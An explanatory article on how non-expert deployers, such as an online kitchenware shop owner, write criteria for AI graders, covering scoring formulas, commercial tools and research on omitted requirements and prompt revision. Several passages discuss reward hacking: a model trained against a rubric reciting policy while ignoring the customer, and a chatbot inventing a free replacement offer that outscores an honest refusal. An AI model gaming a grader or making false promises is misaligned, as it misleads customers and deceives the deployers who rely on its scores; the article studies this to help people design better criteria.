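# How non-experts turn what they want into short written criteria for AI graders

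## Criteria, AI graders and where the translation can fail

An AI grader is a language model that judges whether an AI system's output meets written criteria. People who run AI systems use graders because a chatbot may send far more replies than anyone can read, and because qualities such as tact or usefulness have no exact test. Researchers also call the grader a judge or a verifier.

A criterion is a short natural-language statement of something an output should or should not do. A rubric is a set of criteria, often weighted, that a grader uses to score an output. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, traces the idea to educational measurement and sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and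 an atomic rubric consists of atomic criteria, each a yes-or-no question that checks exactly one thing.

The deployer is the person or organization that sets up an AI system for a purpose and decides what counts as good output. Many deployers are non-experts, meaning they have no training in building or evaluating AI systems, though they may know the task itself better than anyone. They have to describe what they want in a few sentences, which a model then applies without further input from them.

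### How a grader turns a reply into a score

Suppose the owner of an online kitchenware shop has a chatbot answer her customers. She grades its replies on four criteria: stating the refund policy correctly (weight 4), solving the customer's problem (2), being polite (2) and staying under 120 words (2).

The grader receives the customer's message, the chatbot's reply and the criteria. It returns a verdict on each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into one score. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source framework that sends each criterion to the grader in a separate call, so that a pleasant tone does not affect the verdict on accuracy. The framework also requires a written reason with every verdict. Other systems show the grader the whole rubric at once. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) suggests trying the item-by-item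 method for smaller models or long lists of criteria, but checking it against the simpler whole-rubric method.

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle she bought twelve days ago leaks, and asks how to send it back. The chatbot apologises, correctly tells her that the shop gives a full refund within 30 days of purchase and that she is within the limit, and thanks her for her custom. The reply is courteous and short, but it never explains how to return the kettle.

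| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the refund policy correctly | 4 | met | 4 |
| Solves the customer's problem | 2 | unmet | 0 |
| Is polite | 2 | met | 2 |
| Is under 120 words | 2 | met | 2 |

The reply earns 8 of 10 points, a score of 0.8, and the customer still has a leaking kettle. Written generally, with $w_i$ for the weight of criterion $i$ and $v_i$ equal to 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not, the formula in *Autorubric* is

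$$\text{score} = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

where "clip" means that a result below 0 becomes 0 and a result above 1 becomes 1.

Weights can also be negative. A negative criterion describes a fault, and the score drops when the grader finds it. If the owner adds "promises something the shop does not offer" with weight −3, and the chatbot invents a free replacement offer, the sum falls to 4 + 0 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 5. The denominator counts only positive weights, so it stays at 10 and the score is 0.5. For a rubric with only negative criteria, Rao and Callison-Burch use a variant that starts at 1 and subtracts from there.

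This is one convention among several. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for each fault that a response avoids:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i v_i + \sum_{i:\,w_i<0} |w_i|\,(1 - v_i)}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

With the owner's five criteria, the original kettle reply now scores 11/13, or about 0.85, and the version with the false promise scores 8/13, or about 0.62. A blank reply gets 0.2 under the first formula for meeting the word limit, and 0.38 under the second, which also gives it credit for making no false promise. Some products don't use weights. The score in Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics* is the passing rate, which for the kettle reply and the original four criteria would be three out of four if every item counts equally. The same verdicts can therefore produce quite different scores, and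 a deployer who types a weight into a form may not know which formula uses it.

### Where deployers write criteria today

The simplest use is evaluation, in which a deployer scores outputs to compare versions of a system or monitor a live one. Google Cloud's *Manage evaluation metrics* describes custom metrics as natural-language rubrics that a judge model applies to test data and in continuous monitoring. Deployers can supply their own criteria, rating scale and judge model, according to Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA*. Google Cloud's *Define your evaluation metrics* includes a sample metric that grades how simple a story is for a five-year-old, though Google recommends first trying its general quality metric with added guidelines. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its Evals platform and directs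 customers to another tool, Promptfoo.

Evaluation alone doesn't change the outputs. The other uses are forms of optimization, meaning any process that pushes outputs toward higher scores.

The simplest form is to produce several outputs and keep the best. Bernstein's *Best-of-N delegation*, part of the documentation for an open-source tool, describes several coding agents attempting the same task in parallel. The tool scores each attempt on measures such as passing tests and running time, and a cheap model ranks the candidates against a rubric.

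Prompt optimization rewrites a model's instructions without changing the model. In May 2026 Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released a tool that tries a prompt, has a grader score the responses, rewrites the prompt and repeats. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces new advanced prompt optimization and migration tool* describes "steering criteria" for people who know the qualities they want but would rather not write full grading instructions. A deployer can enter up to five per prompt, each from one word to a few sentences long. The example in AWS's *Define evaluation methods* uses "PROFESSIONAL" and "CONCISE". Google Cloud's *Few-shot prompt optimizer* describes a similar tool that takes criteria such as "Under 50 words", together with a true-or-false verdict on each past response, and proposes better instructions.

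AWS inserts the deployer's steering criteria into a ready-made judge prompt, so the grader receives more than the deployer's words. In its published default prompt, AWS already tells the judge to score accuracy, completeness and expression, and to treat shorter answers as always better unless the task specifically calls for something else. A deployer who enters only "PROFESSIONAL" has therefore probably also asked for brevity. Deployers who write their own full judge prompt have more influence but not full control, because AWS directs the judge to give their criterion between 0.3 and 0.6 of the total weight and the rest to the built-in criteria.

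Reinforcement fine-tuning changes the model itself. The model answers many prompts, a grader scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists two OpenAI models that can be trained, o4-mini and (by invitation) GPT-5, and two that can grade, GPT-4o and o3-mini. A formula can combine several graders' scores into one, so the shop owner could give each criterion its own grader and put her weights in the formula. OpenAI is closing its own version. It stopped accepting organizations new to fine-tuning in May 2026, and existing customers lose the ability to start jobs on January 6, 2027. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) is written for developers and machine-learning practitioners who already know the company's programming tools, so the method was never aimed at shop owners.

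Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, have made grader criteria much more accessible to ordinary users. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes how a user of the coding agent Claude Code types one condition in plain language. After each turn, a small, fast model judges whether the condition is met, not yet met, or impossible. If it is not yet met, the agent keeps working, using the grader's reason as guidance. The grader can read only the conversation and cannot open files or run commands, so it has to rely on the results the agent displays. Tencent's *Keep CodeBuddy Working Until a Goal Is Met* describes a nearly identical command.

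A fuller version uses a whole rubric. In Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a grader with a separate context scores the agent's work and sends back an explanation, and the agent revises. The default limit is three revisions and the maximum is twenty. Anthropic advises deployers to write that a data file "contains a price column with numeric values" rather than that the data looks good, because vague criteria produce noisy grades. Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, build such a loop for a research brief. The grader fetches every cited web page and checks every quotation, and the writer revises until the brief passes. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* lists these loops among three patterns that cover the vast majority of production uses the company has seen. They are probably where a non-expert is most likely to write a criterion that a model then works to satisfy.

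### Three gaps

Between what the shop owner wants and what her chatbot ends up doing, meaning can slip in three places.

The first gap is misspecification, which is any mismatch between what the written criteria reward and what their author wants. The most basic form is underspecification, where the author leaves out a requirement that matters, so conflicting behaviors remain acceptable. The owner may want to handle angry customers personally, but none of her four criteria mentions this. A reply that passes an angry customer on to her can then score the same as one that keeps him talking to the chatbot. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of guiding questions for people who use AI graders, borrows from the social sciences the distinction between a concept and the indicators that stand in for it, and has users write down what their criteria miss and whose values they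 embed. These questions are hard to answer alone, so it helps to use elicitation, which is any method of drawing out what a person wants, such as questions, interviews or examples to judge. What people want can also change as they judge actual outputs, leading them to revise their criteria, which researchers call criteria drift.

A second gap is between a criterion's wording and the grader's interpretation of it. Suppose a customer asks where his parcel is, and the chatbot politely gives him the correct delivery date in thirty words without mentioning refunds. One criterion, with a weight of 4, is that the reply states the refund policy correctly. A grader that treats silence as failure marks this criterion unmet, and the reply scores 6 out of 10. *Autorubric* also lets a grader answer that it cannot assess a criterion. If the deployer has chosen to skip such criteria, the calculation leaves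 out the weight of 4, and the same reply scores 6 out of 6.

Such differences also appear with carefully written criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade the same reports from three AI research systems, using 931 criteria written by experienced AI researchers. The two graders agreed on 78.5% of verdicts. Both ranked the three systems in the same order, but OpenAI's system averaged 0.62 with one grader and 0.77 with the other. The choice of grader might not matter to a deployer who only wants to know which system is better, but it would determine whether OpenAI's system met a pass mark of 0.7.

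The third gap is between the score and the behavior that results when a model is optimized for it. In the parcel example, if the grader treats silence as failure, a reply that recites the refund policy, wishes the customer a lovely day and ignores his question earns 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 points, while the reply that tells him when the parcel will come earns 6. Hardly any human assistant would write the first reply, so the fault might never show up in an ordinary sample of messages, but training that favors high scores could easily lead a model to write such replies. In reward hacking, the score rises while the quality it was meant to measure falls. OpenAI's *Graders* describes the sign of it as high marks from the model grader and poor ones from human experts, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) similarly measures hacking as the difference between the training score and an independent signal of quality.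 Optimization can enlarge errors that began in either of the first two gaps.

Mahmoud and colleagues show how to keep the gaps apart, which is useful because they need different repairs. They trained small open models on medical and scientific questions. To isolate misreading, they compared the grader used in training with a panel of three stronger models that applied the same rubric. To find faults in the rubric itself, they compared strong graders that had the rubric with strong graders that judged overall quality without it. A better grader can reduce misreading, but it will only apply an incomplete rubric more faithfully. The design is limited for present purposes because its rubrics came from an existing dataset, so there was no deployer to consult. The graders without a rubric stood in for what a person would have wanted, and their idea of a good reply may differ from the shop owner's.

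Few studies cover lay deployers who write grader criteria and then optimize a model against them. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, students and domain experts, and it applies only partly to the shop owner. Programmers are used to testing what they write and to machines that take words literally. Students in an experiment don't risk losing customers. Domain experts know their field as she knows her shop, but they often write rubrics as paid work, with instructions and someone to check the result. Mistakes that people make despite those advantages will probably appear in her criteria too. It is much less certain how often they would appear, or whether a remedy that helped a programmer would help her.

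## What people leave out when they say what they want

The shop owner wrote four criteria and left out at least one thing she cares about. In *Generating Objectives*, decision researchers Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) measured how common such omissions are. They had business students write down what mattered to them in an important personal decision, then showed them a longer list and counted what they had missed.

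### Objectives that people recognize but don't list

In the first study, researchers asked MBA students to imagine that they were still choosing a business school and to list every objective relevant to the choice, on a page with 19 blank lines. The next page held a master list of 28 possible objectives, such as "geographic location" and "availability of electives", which the researchers had drawn up with help from earlier students. The students ticked the objectives relevant to them and matched these to their own lists. A ticked objective without a match was one they considered relevant but had not written down.

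A second study repeated the exercise with executive MBA students. The third used a decision that first-year students still had to make, the choice of a summer internship. The students had a week to think, a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult other people.

| Participants analysed | Decision | Relevant objectives (average) | Listed unaided | Recognized only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
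| 62 MBA students | Business school | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 70 executive MBA students | Business school | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| 28 first-year MBA students | Summer internship | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Bond and colleagues summarise the omissions as "nearly half", though these averages come to slightly more than half, between 53% and 56%.

The objectives people left out mattered to them. In the internship study, participants rated importance from 1 to 9, giving an average of 6.8 to the objectives they had missed and 7.4 to those they had listed. By comparison, an ordinary objective that few of them had ticked got 4.7, and one the researchers had made up got 2.9. In the second study, participants ranked their objectives about a week later, and 35% had failed to list the one they ranked first.

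Laziness doesn't seem to explain the omissions. If it did, the participants who listed the fewest objectives should have recognized the most new ones, but in the first study the correlation was slightly positive and not statistically significant. Participants may have ticked extra items to look thorough, although they were anonymous and their low rating for the made-up objective suggests they were paying attention. A harder problem is that reading a well-phrased objective can create a want as well as recall one, and the design can't fully separate the two. This may not matter much for grading, because if the shop owner would endorse a criterion as soon as she saw it, she would probably want the grader to apply it.

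Keeney found a similar result under better conditions in a mid-1990s case study of Seagate Software. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them on neglected topics and sent each a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half. Six named no objectives related to customer value, although Keeney's prompts covered customers. The executives agreed as a group that the combined list described what the company wanted, but individuals may not have shared every objective, so the 36% may reflect different priorities as well as forgetting.

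Bond and colleagues attribute the omissions to people picturing the decision narrowly, so that only some of their objectives come to mind. The week of reflection in the internship study did not produce noticeably fuller lists, so telling a deployer to think harder may not help much. The researchers did not test whether incomplete lists lead to worse decisions. An incomplete list might not lead to a worse choice of school, because a student who forgot to write down "location" will still notice on a visit that the campus is in the wrong city. A grader that works from the written list can't correct an omission this way.

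### What customers don't tell analysts

Requirements engineering, the part of software development that establishes what a system should do, has dealt for decades with people leaving things out when they say what they want. A requirement is something the system must do or a limit it must stay within, whether or not anyone has written it down. An analyst interviews the customer and turns the answers into a document that programmers work from.

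Practitioners regard omission as their most common serious problem. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016) reports a survey (NaPiRE) of 228 organizations in ten countries. Each organization's representative chose the five most critical problems from a list of 21. Incomplete or hidden requirements came first, with 109 votes (48%), and 43 respondents considered them a major cause of project failure. A third of respondents chose overly abstract requirements as a problem. *Preventing Incomplete/Hidden Requirements* (Kalinowski, Felderer and colleagues, 2016) covers two countries in more detail: Austria, where 9 of 14 respondents chose incomplete or hidden requirements, and Brazil, where 31 of 74 did. The international survey seems to include these same respondents, so the figures don't confirm it independently.

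The respondents in those two countries were mainly project managers and business analysts. They blamed inexperienced or poorly qualified analysts, missing knowledge of the customer's field and unclear business needs. The shop owner has no analyst, so her criteria may well be less complete than the documents the respondents complained about. The survey records opinions from 2014 and 2015, and the numbers may have changed since. According to *Technical Debt and Waste in Non-Functional Requirements Documentation* (2019), a 2018 round reached 42 countries, but changes to the questionnaire limit comparison with earlier results.

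*The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021), an interview study at 12 companies, lists tacit knowledge as a difficulty and notes that none of the studies it compared had identified it. Those studies may have missed it because project teams can report only the omissions they eventually discover.

*Ambiguity and tacit knowledge in requirements elicitation interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that a customer has but for any reason does not pass on to the analyst. To observe it, Ferrari played the analyst in 34 simulated interviews. The customers, 11 experts in fields such as medicine and agronomy and 7 software engineers, brought ideas for new software.

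Some people left out facts that seemed too familiar to mention. An art historian wanted a system to help attribute paintings to artists. He knew that many of the relevant photographs existed only on paper, but he did not think this was important. It came out when the analyst asked whether the pictures were .jpg or .tiff files. Gause and Weinberg, whose older account the researchers summarise, trace missing information to failures of recall and to a tendency to leave out self-evident facts. Bond's students are an example of the first cause, and the art historian is an example of the second.

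Customers left out other requirements because they had not thought of them. A customer who wanted a smart elevator discussed its functions and safety at length, but neither he nor the analyst thought of certification. A physician first said that his diagnostic system should reduce needless visits to dermatologists. When the analyst pointed out an inconsistency, the physician hesitated for ten seconds, then decided that the main aim was to help general practitioners recognize severe conditions.

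The analyst marked 232 fragments of speech as ambiguous, and more than nine in ten of them led to the discovery of something the customer had not said. In the interviews with domain experts, 61% of these discoveries concerned the customer's field, while in those with software engineers, 59% concerned requirements for the system. The researchers call the figures informative but not a rigorous test, since they conducted the interviews and classified the results themselves. Still, the pattern plausibly applies to the shop owner, who is an expert in her shop and is likely to leave out how it works.

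Recovering missing knowledge this way depends on the listener noticing that something is unclear. One customer wanted an automatic baby swing with "something that can change". The analyst thought she meant the speed of the rocking, until a later remark about the controls revealed that she meant the direction. In *Interview Review*, Ferrari, Spoletini and colleagues (2017) examined how often analysts miss such ambiguities. Two of the researchers reviewed recordings of ten role-played interviews between students. Of the 82 ambiguities found in total, 46% were noticed only by the reviewers. The reviewers were much more experienced than the student analysts, and many students did not question their customers closely, so professionals may miss a smaller share. A follow-up by Ferrari and Gnesi (2018), in *Interview review*, also found a considerable number of undetected ambiguities.

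If a customer never mentions a topic, there is no unclear phrase to prompt a question about it. *What Stakeholders Will or Won't Say* describes how people may volunteer information on some topics and stay silent on others unless asked. An AI grader normally does not ask questions, and it receives the criteria after any conversation that could have improved them.

Customers do not, however, have a complete set of wants in mind before the interview. In *How Do Requirements Evolve During Elicitation?* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Debnath, 2022), a fictional customer started with about 50 user stories, short statements of what a user wants from a system. Participants acting as analysts interviewed this customer twice and wrote their own sets of 50 to 60. The researchers compared the work of 30 analysts with the original set. Only 30% to 38% of the analysts' stories had content already present in the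 customer's initial ideas. Most of the rest refined those ideas, and 12% to 20% of the stories were completely new. Analysts tended to add security and privacy, which the customer had not considered.

The researchers conclude that customers and analysts create requirements together. The comparison tracks what the analysts wrote, not what the customer would have paid for, so some additions may have been the analysts' own preferences. Still, the comparison suggests that the shop owner's criteria can be incomplete even if she remembers everything she currently wants.

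### How models handle unstated requirements

Language models have a lot of common knowledge, so they might fill in much of what people leave out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this for models that write outputs, using the tasks of giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. For each task, the researchers collected 20 plausible requirements, taken from existing prompts or proposed by GPT-4o, and kept those that at least one of three human annotators considered important.

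The researchers then wrote prompts that each stated 10 of the 20 requirements, rotating them so that each requirement appeared in half of the prompts. They ran the prompts on Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and used a short program or an AI grader to check every output against all 20 requirements. In a sample of 1,095 verdicts, these checks agreed with a human annotator 95.6% of the time.

In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for formatting requirements, since models tend to do things like open with a summary without being told to. It was 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations, such as warning a traveller about weather that could make a planned activity inaccessible. Only about one in seven of the requirements taken from existing prompts was conditional. Developers therefore seem to spend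 much of their effort stating requirements that models would meet anyway, and to overlook the kind that models most often miss.

Unstated requirements were also less stable when models were updated. Yang and colleagues compared three successive versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. After an update, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A deployer who had relied on skimmable text without asking for it would have had no written requirement to check the new version against.

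Writing every requirement into the prompt made the models less reliable at meeting them. When a prompt stated a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, such as explaining code to a beginner and describing all its error handling. Models also got worse at requirements with no obvious conflict. GPT-4o, for instance, became 81.3% less accurate at using analogies and examples.

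Results were similar on two other tasks, health advice and lesson planning, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the experiment involved no deployers, and a model suggested many of the requirements. The 41.1% figure therefore applies to a curated list of requirements, not to what people actually forget. The models are also old by late-2026 standards. Current ones may well do better, since o3-mini, the strongest of the three main models, was the best at meeting unstated requirements.

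No direct replication on 2026 models seems to exist, but several papers from that year study related questions. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tests models on programming tasks with incomplete descriptions. The models' answers became 2.79 times as inconsistent on average, which might alert a user that something was missing. But on 50.3% to 73.0% of the incomplete tasks in one benchmark, all ten programs that a model wrote behaved identically, so comparing them would not have revealed the gap. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tests five models on factual questions after removing the thing each question was about. The models asked for clarification on only 33.7% of these prompts, and the error rate on the questions they answered rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

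The evidence on whether more detail helps is mixed. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) found that prompts with instructions gave better and steadier results than minimal ones when models sorted texts into categories. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) classifies 54 cases in which a less specific description turned a failure by Claude Sonnet 4 into a correct program. Detail can therefore make a model's output worse, but because these cases are all successes, they don't show how often leaving detail out does harm.

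### When it makes sense to leave things unsaid

People may often have good reason to leave things out, because speaking takes time and listeners fill gaps well. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi give the example that when someone says they went to the bank to open an account, no listener thinks of a riverbank. Similarly, a shop owner who tells a new assistant to be polite doesn't need to tell him to answer in the customer's language.

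Yang and colleagues provide some support for this view. They built a tool that searched for the best subset of requirements to state in a prompt. On Llama 3.3, it improved average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%, partly by dropping instructions that the model followed by default. But the tool scored each prompt by how well the outputs met all the requirements, including those the prompt left out. Omitting a requirement from the prompt was safe because the scoring still covered it, whereas if a deployer omits one from the rubric, there may be no other check for it.

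The trade-off can be written as a simple inequality. Let $p$ be the share of replies that respect a requirement when no criterion mentions it, and $q$ the share when one does. Let $n$ be the number of replies to which it applies, $L$ the cost of each failure, and $c$ the cost of adding the criterion, including the owner's time and any loss on other qualities. Adding it is worthwhile when

$$n\,(q-p)\,L > c.$$

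In a conversation between two people, there are few replies and each is often likely to meet a requirement nobody stated, so it is sensible to leave the requirement out. A chatbot may send thousands of replies, and even the 98% rate that Yang and colleagues count as success would allow 100 failures in 5,000.

Leaving something out of a rubric can still be harmless. If every version of the chatbot already answers in the customer's language, a criterion for this would raise every score below 1 but wouldn't change which reply ranks first, so the owner can omit it when she compares those versions. If she then trains a model to score higher on the rubric, she can no longer assume that it will answer in the customer's language as reliably, because training may favor replies that the earlier versions never produced.

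A gap in the criteria is harder to fill when the grader must return a separate verdict on each criterion. A human assistant who sees a troubling reply can mention it even if nobody asked, but a grader with four yes-or-no questions can record a fifth problem only by stretching one of the four to cover it. Missing local facts are also hard to fill in. A capable model may already apply the rule that shops should keep their promises, but somebody has to tell it which promises this shop can keep.

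Adding a criterion may also cause fewer problems for a grader than for the model that writes the reply. The models in Yang's experiment had to satisfy up to 19 requirements in one text, while a grader can check them in separate calls. But each new criterion with a positive weight reduces the others' share of the score, and a model trained on the rubric still has to satisfy all the criteria at once.

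### The promise that the shop owner never mentions

These studies suggest the owner would miss a criterion like "Promises only what the shop will do." It may not come to mind when she thinks about good replies, or it may seem too obvious to write down. And it matters mainly when a customer wants something the shop doesn't offer.

Suppose a customer's kettle starts leaking 45 days after purchase, outside the 30-day refund period. One reply politely explains the policy and says the shop can't help. A second explains the policy equally well, then promises a free replacement by courier the next day. The shop doesn't offer this, but the grader doesn't have that information, so it could reasonably judge that only the second reply solves the problem.

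| Reply | Score on the four criteria | Score with the missing criterion added (weight 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest refusal | 8/10 = 0.80 | 11/13 = 0.85 |
| False promise | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/13 = 0.77 |

Adding the missing criterion reverses the ranking only if its weight is greater than 2, the number of points the false promise gains for seeming to solve the problem. The grader must also be able to tell that the promise is false, so the owner would have to supply a list of what the shop will do for customers. The domain experts in Ferrari's interviews tended not to volunteer this kind of knowledge.

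She might hope to spot the omission by reading replies. Yang and colleagues give a formula for the number of outputs a person must inspect to discover a missing requirement with probability $P$:

$$N = \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1 - p_{\text{relevant}}\, p_{\text{violated}}\, p_{\text{noticed}})}$$

The three probabilities in the denominator are the chance that the requirement applies to an output, the chance that such an output violates it, and the chance that the reader notices the violation. The formula assumes that outputs are independent. For example, 5% of customers might ask for something the shop doesn't offer, the chatbot might make a false promise to a fifth of them, and the owner might notice half of those promises. She would then need to read about 600 replies for a 95% chance of noticing at least one false promise. If she noticed every false promise, she would still need to read about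 300.

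## How non-experts write and revise instructions for AI models

When a reply or a score looks wrong to the shop owner, she will probably change the wording of her criteria and see what happens. Researchers have rarely watched anyone revise grader criteria this way, but they have watched non-experts revise prompts, the instructions that tell a model what to produce.

### Trial and error with a recipe chatbot

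Much of this research builds on an experiment in *Why Johnny Can’t Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked ten people who were not AI experts to improve a chatbot that talks an amateur cook through a recipe. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, and participants could change its behavior only by editing its prompt.

The researchers built BotDesigner, a no-code tool for the task. A user writes instructions, chats with the resulting bot and marks the replies that went wrong. The user can then test a changed prompt on saved conversations to see whether it fixes the marked replies.

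Participants made little use of the tool's support for systematic testing. They chatted until the bot did something they disliked, changed an instruction to deal with it, and went on chatting. The researchers call this approach opportunistic.

Participants also generalized from single cases. If a new instruction worked once, they tended to consider the problem solved without trying it in a different conversation. They might also conclude from one failure that GPT-3 couldn't do what they wanted, although another phrasing could have worked.

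Many of their expectations came from giving instructions to people. They preferred to tell the bot what to do rather than show it examples of good replies, and they were reluctant to repeat themselves, even though examples and repetition were among the more effective ways to steer GPT-3. Both habits make sense with a human assistant, who might find a repeated instruction insulting.

Ten people are enough to illustrate such habits but too few to estimate how common they are. GPT-3 was also much worse at following instructions than later models, so some of the difficulty came from the model.

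### Why one successful run is weak evidence

Testing an instruction once is not enough, because the same prompt does not reliably produce the same result. *StudentEval* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) shows this with data from 80 students at three US institutions who had taken a single programming course. Each student saw the name of a small program and a few examples of what it should return, then described in English what it should do. OpenAI's Codex wrote the program from that description, and the study's platform tested it and showed the student which tests had failed. The student could then try again or move on.

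The students wrote 1,749 prompts for 48 problems. Codex could solve all of them, since it had already written a working program from an expert's description of each. Even so, 450 of the students' first attempts failed and 187 succeeded.

Babe and colleagues then had other code models write 200 programs from each prompt. Nearly 10% of the prompts that had worked for a student produced a correct program less than a fifth of the time with the smaller models, and fewer than 3% did with the larger ones. Some of these prompts may have suited Codex better than the models that replaced it, so the figures don't measure luck alone. But a single model could also turn the same prompt into programs that behaved differently. StarCoderBase, one of the larger models, wrote about two such programs per prompt on average, and at least seven from one fairly clear description of how to capitalize alternate letters.

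People who stop at the first success will tend to keep unreliable prompts. Suppose a prompt works with probability $p$ on each run, and its author submits it $k$ times with small changes that make no real difference. The chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a prompt works a fifth of the time, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success. The writer will then probably credit the last wording they tried, and may reuse it elsewhere.

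### Missing content or poor phrasing

When a prompt fails, its author can add information or reword what is already there. Students and teachers have often blamed the wording, especially beginners' weak technical vocabulary. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on the StudentEval prompts.

To measure the effect of vocabulary, researchers replaced students' terms for 12 programming concepts with other terms that students commonly use, some correct and some not. They then compared how often small and large versions of Llama 3.1 wrote a correct program before and after each swap. Replacing a non-standard term with the standard one did not reliably improve the results, but some wrong terms, such as "set" for a list or "print" for "return", made them worse. In Python, a set is a different kind of data from a list, and printing a result is different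 from returning it.

To measure the effect of a prompt's content, experienced programming teachers listed the pieces of information, or clues, that each problem's prompt should contain. One problem was to calculate a shopping bill with tax. A student explained the multiplication and the tax correctly, but the program failed because the expected answers had two decimal places. The student added a sentence about rounding, and the next program passed.

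The researchers followed 303 such sequences of attempts. A student's last prompt succeeded 86% of the time when it contained every clue, compared with 40% when at least one was missing. In some of the successes with a missing clue, the information was still available from the program's name or from expected answers the student had written into the prompt.

The evidence about the clues is weaker than the evidence from the vocabulary experiment. The teachers drew up the list of clues partly from what successful prompts contained, so some of the association with success comes from how the list was made. Students who included every clue may also have been better at describing programs in other ways. The researchers did not run the more direct test of adding missing clues to failed prompts.

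Still, the way students got stuck supports the same explanation. Some edited a prompt and returned to a failure they had already seen. Students who entered such a cycle eventually solved the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% for the others. Nine in ten edits within cycles involved missing clues, but three quarters of the edits only reworked information already in the prompt. Of the 44 sequences that escaped a cycle, 13 did so by adding a clue, 20 by adding detail to an existing clue, and only 7 through a trivial change.

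Writing longer prompts did not guarantee that students included what was needed. Their first prompts averaged about 29 words. After several attempts, the final prompts averaged 38 words for students who succeeded and 36 for those who failed. Babe and colleagues observed that students kept adding to their text even when starting again might have been better.

Phrasing may matter more for the shop owner than it did for these students. A shopping bill can be described so completely that any competent programmer would write an equivalent program, but a complete description of politeness is hard to imagine. Even in the programming tasks, some prompts with all the clues failed because a phrase was ambiguous. One said to add an entry "if the key is a planet", and the model interpreted this as any entry in the data, because the data was called "planets".

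### What people don't know when they write a prompt

The students often couldn't tell what was missing, even with failed tests in front of them. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, based on research into how people plan and solve problems. They propose that people who write prompts may not know what the task should involve, how to instruct the model to do it, or what to expect from the result.

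Subramonyam and colleagues' main example is a person who asks a model to "write a toast for Taylor". A friend who wrote the toast would have to decide whether to mention golf, how long to speak and how much to joke about retirement. People usually make these decisions while writing, so someone who delegates the writing may never make them. Subramonyam and colleagues call this the capability gap. It differs from forgetting an objective, because the person may not have formed one yet.

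A person who has made those decisions still has to put them into words that the model will interpret as intended. This is the instruction gap. "Make it funny" could produce gentle teasing or a string of puns, and a writer who doesn't know how the model responds to such words can't easily predict which.

The intentionality gap appears when someone asks an AI model for a toast and receives a draft. People who write their own toast compare each draft with a plan, but someone who has only stated a goal has no plan to judge the text against. They may accept something merely adequate, or become attached to the first version and improve only its details. Revising after each output therefore isn't always a good substitute for thinking beforehand.

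The paper is theoretical and does not test the three gaps on users, but it suggests that experience with the task matters. A shop owner who answered customers herself for years has probably made most of the relevant decisions many times, even if she can't list them all. Someone who sets up an AI system for work they have never done has less to compare its output with.

### Ordinary users build comment filters

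The experiment closest to writing grader criteria asked people to describe the online comments they did not want to read. For *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) recruited 37 people without programming experience, mostly undergraduates at two US universities. Participants imagined that they ran a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral, and that they needed to filter the comments.

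Each participant first marked 100 real comments as "keep" or "remove" according to their own taste. They then had 15 minutes to build a filter with each of three systems, in random order. In one system, they labeled more comments, and a conventional algorithm learned from the labels. In another, they wrote keyword rules. In the third, they wrote prompts describing categories of unwanted comments, and GPT-4 applied the prompts. The researchers tested all the filters against the participant's 100 labels.

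They used several measures. Precision is the share of removed comments that the participant wanted removed, and recall is the share of unwanted comments that the filter caught. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Accuracy is the share of all 100 comments that the filter handled correctly.

| Measure, from 0 to 1 | Prompts compared with labeling | Prompts compared with rules |
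|---|---|---|
| Recall | +0.205 | +0.232 |
| Precision | +0.074 (not significant) | −0.023 (not significant) |
| F1 | +0.141 | +0.105 |
| Accuracy | −0.003 (not significant) | +0.001 (not significant) |

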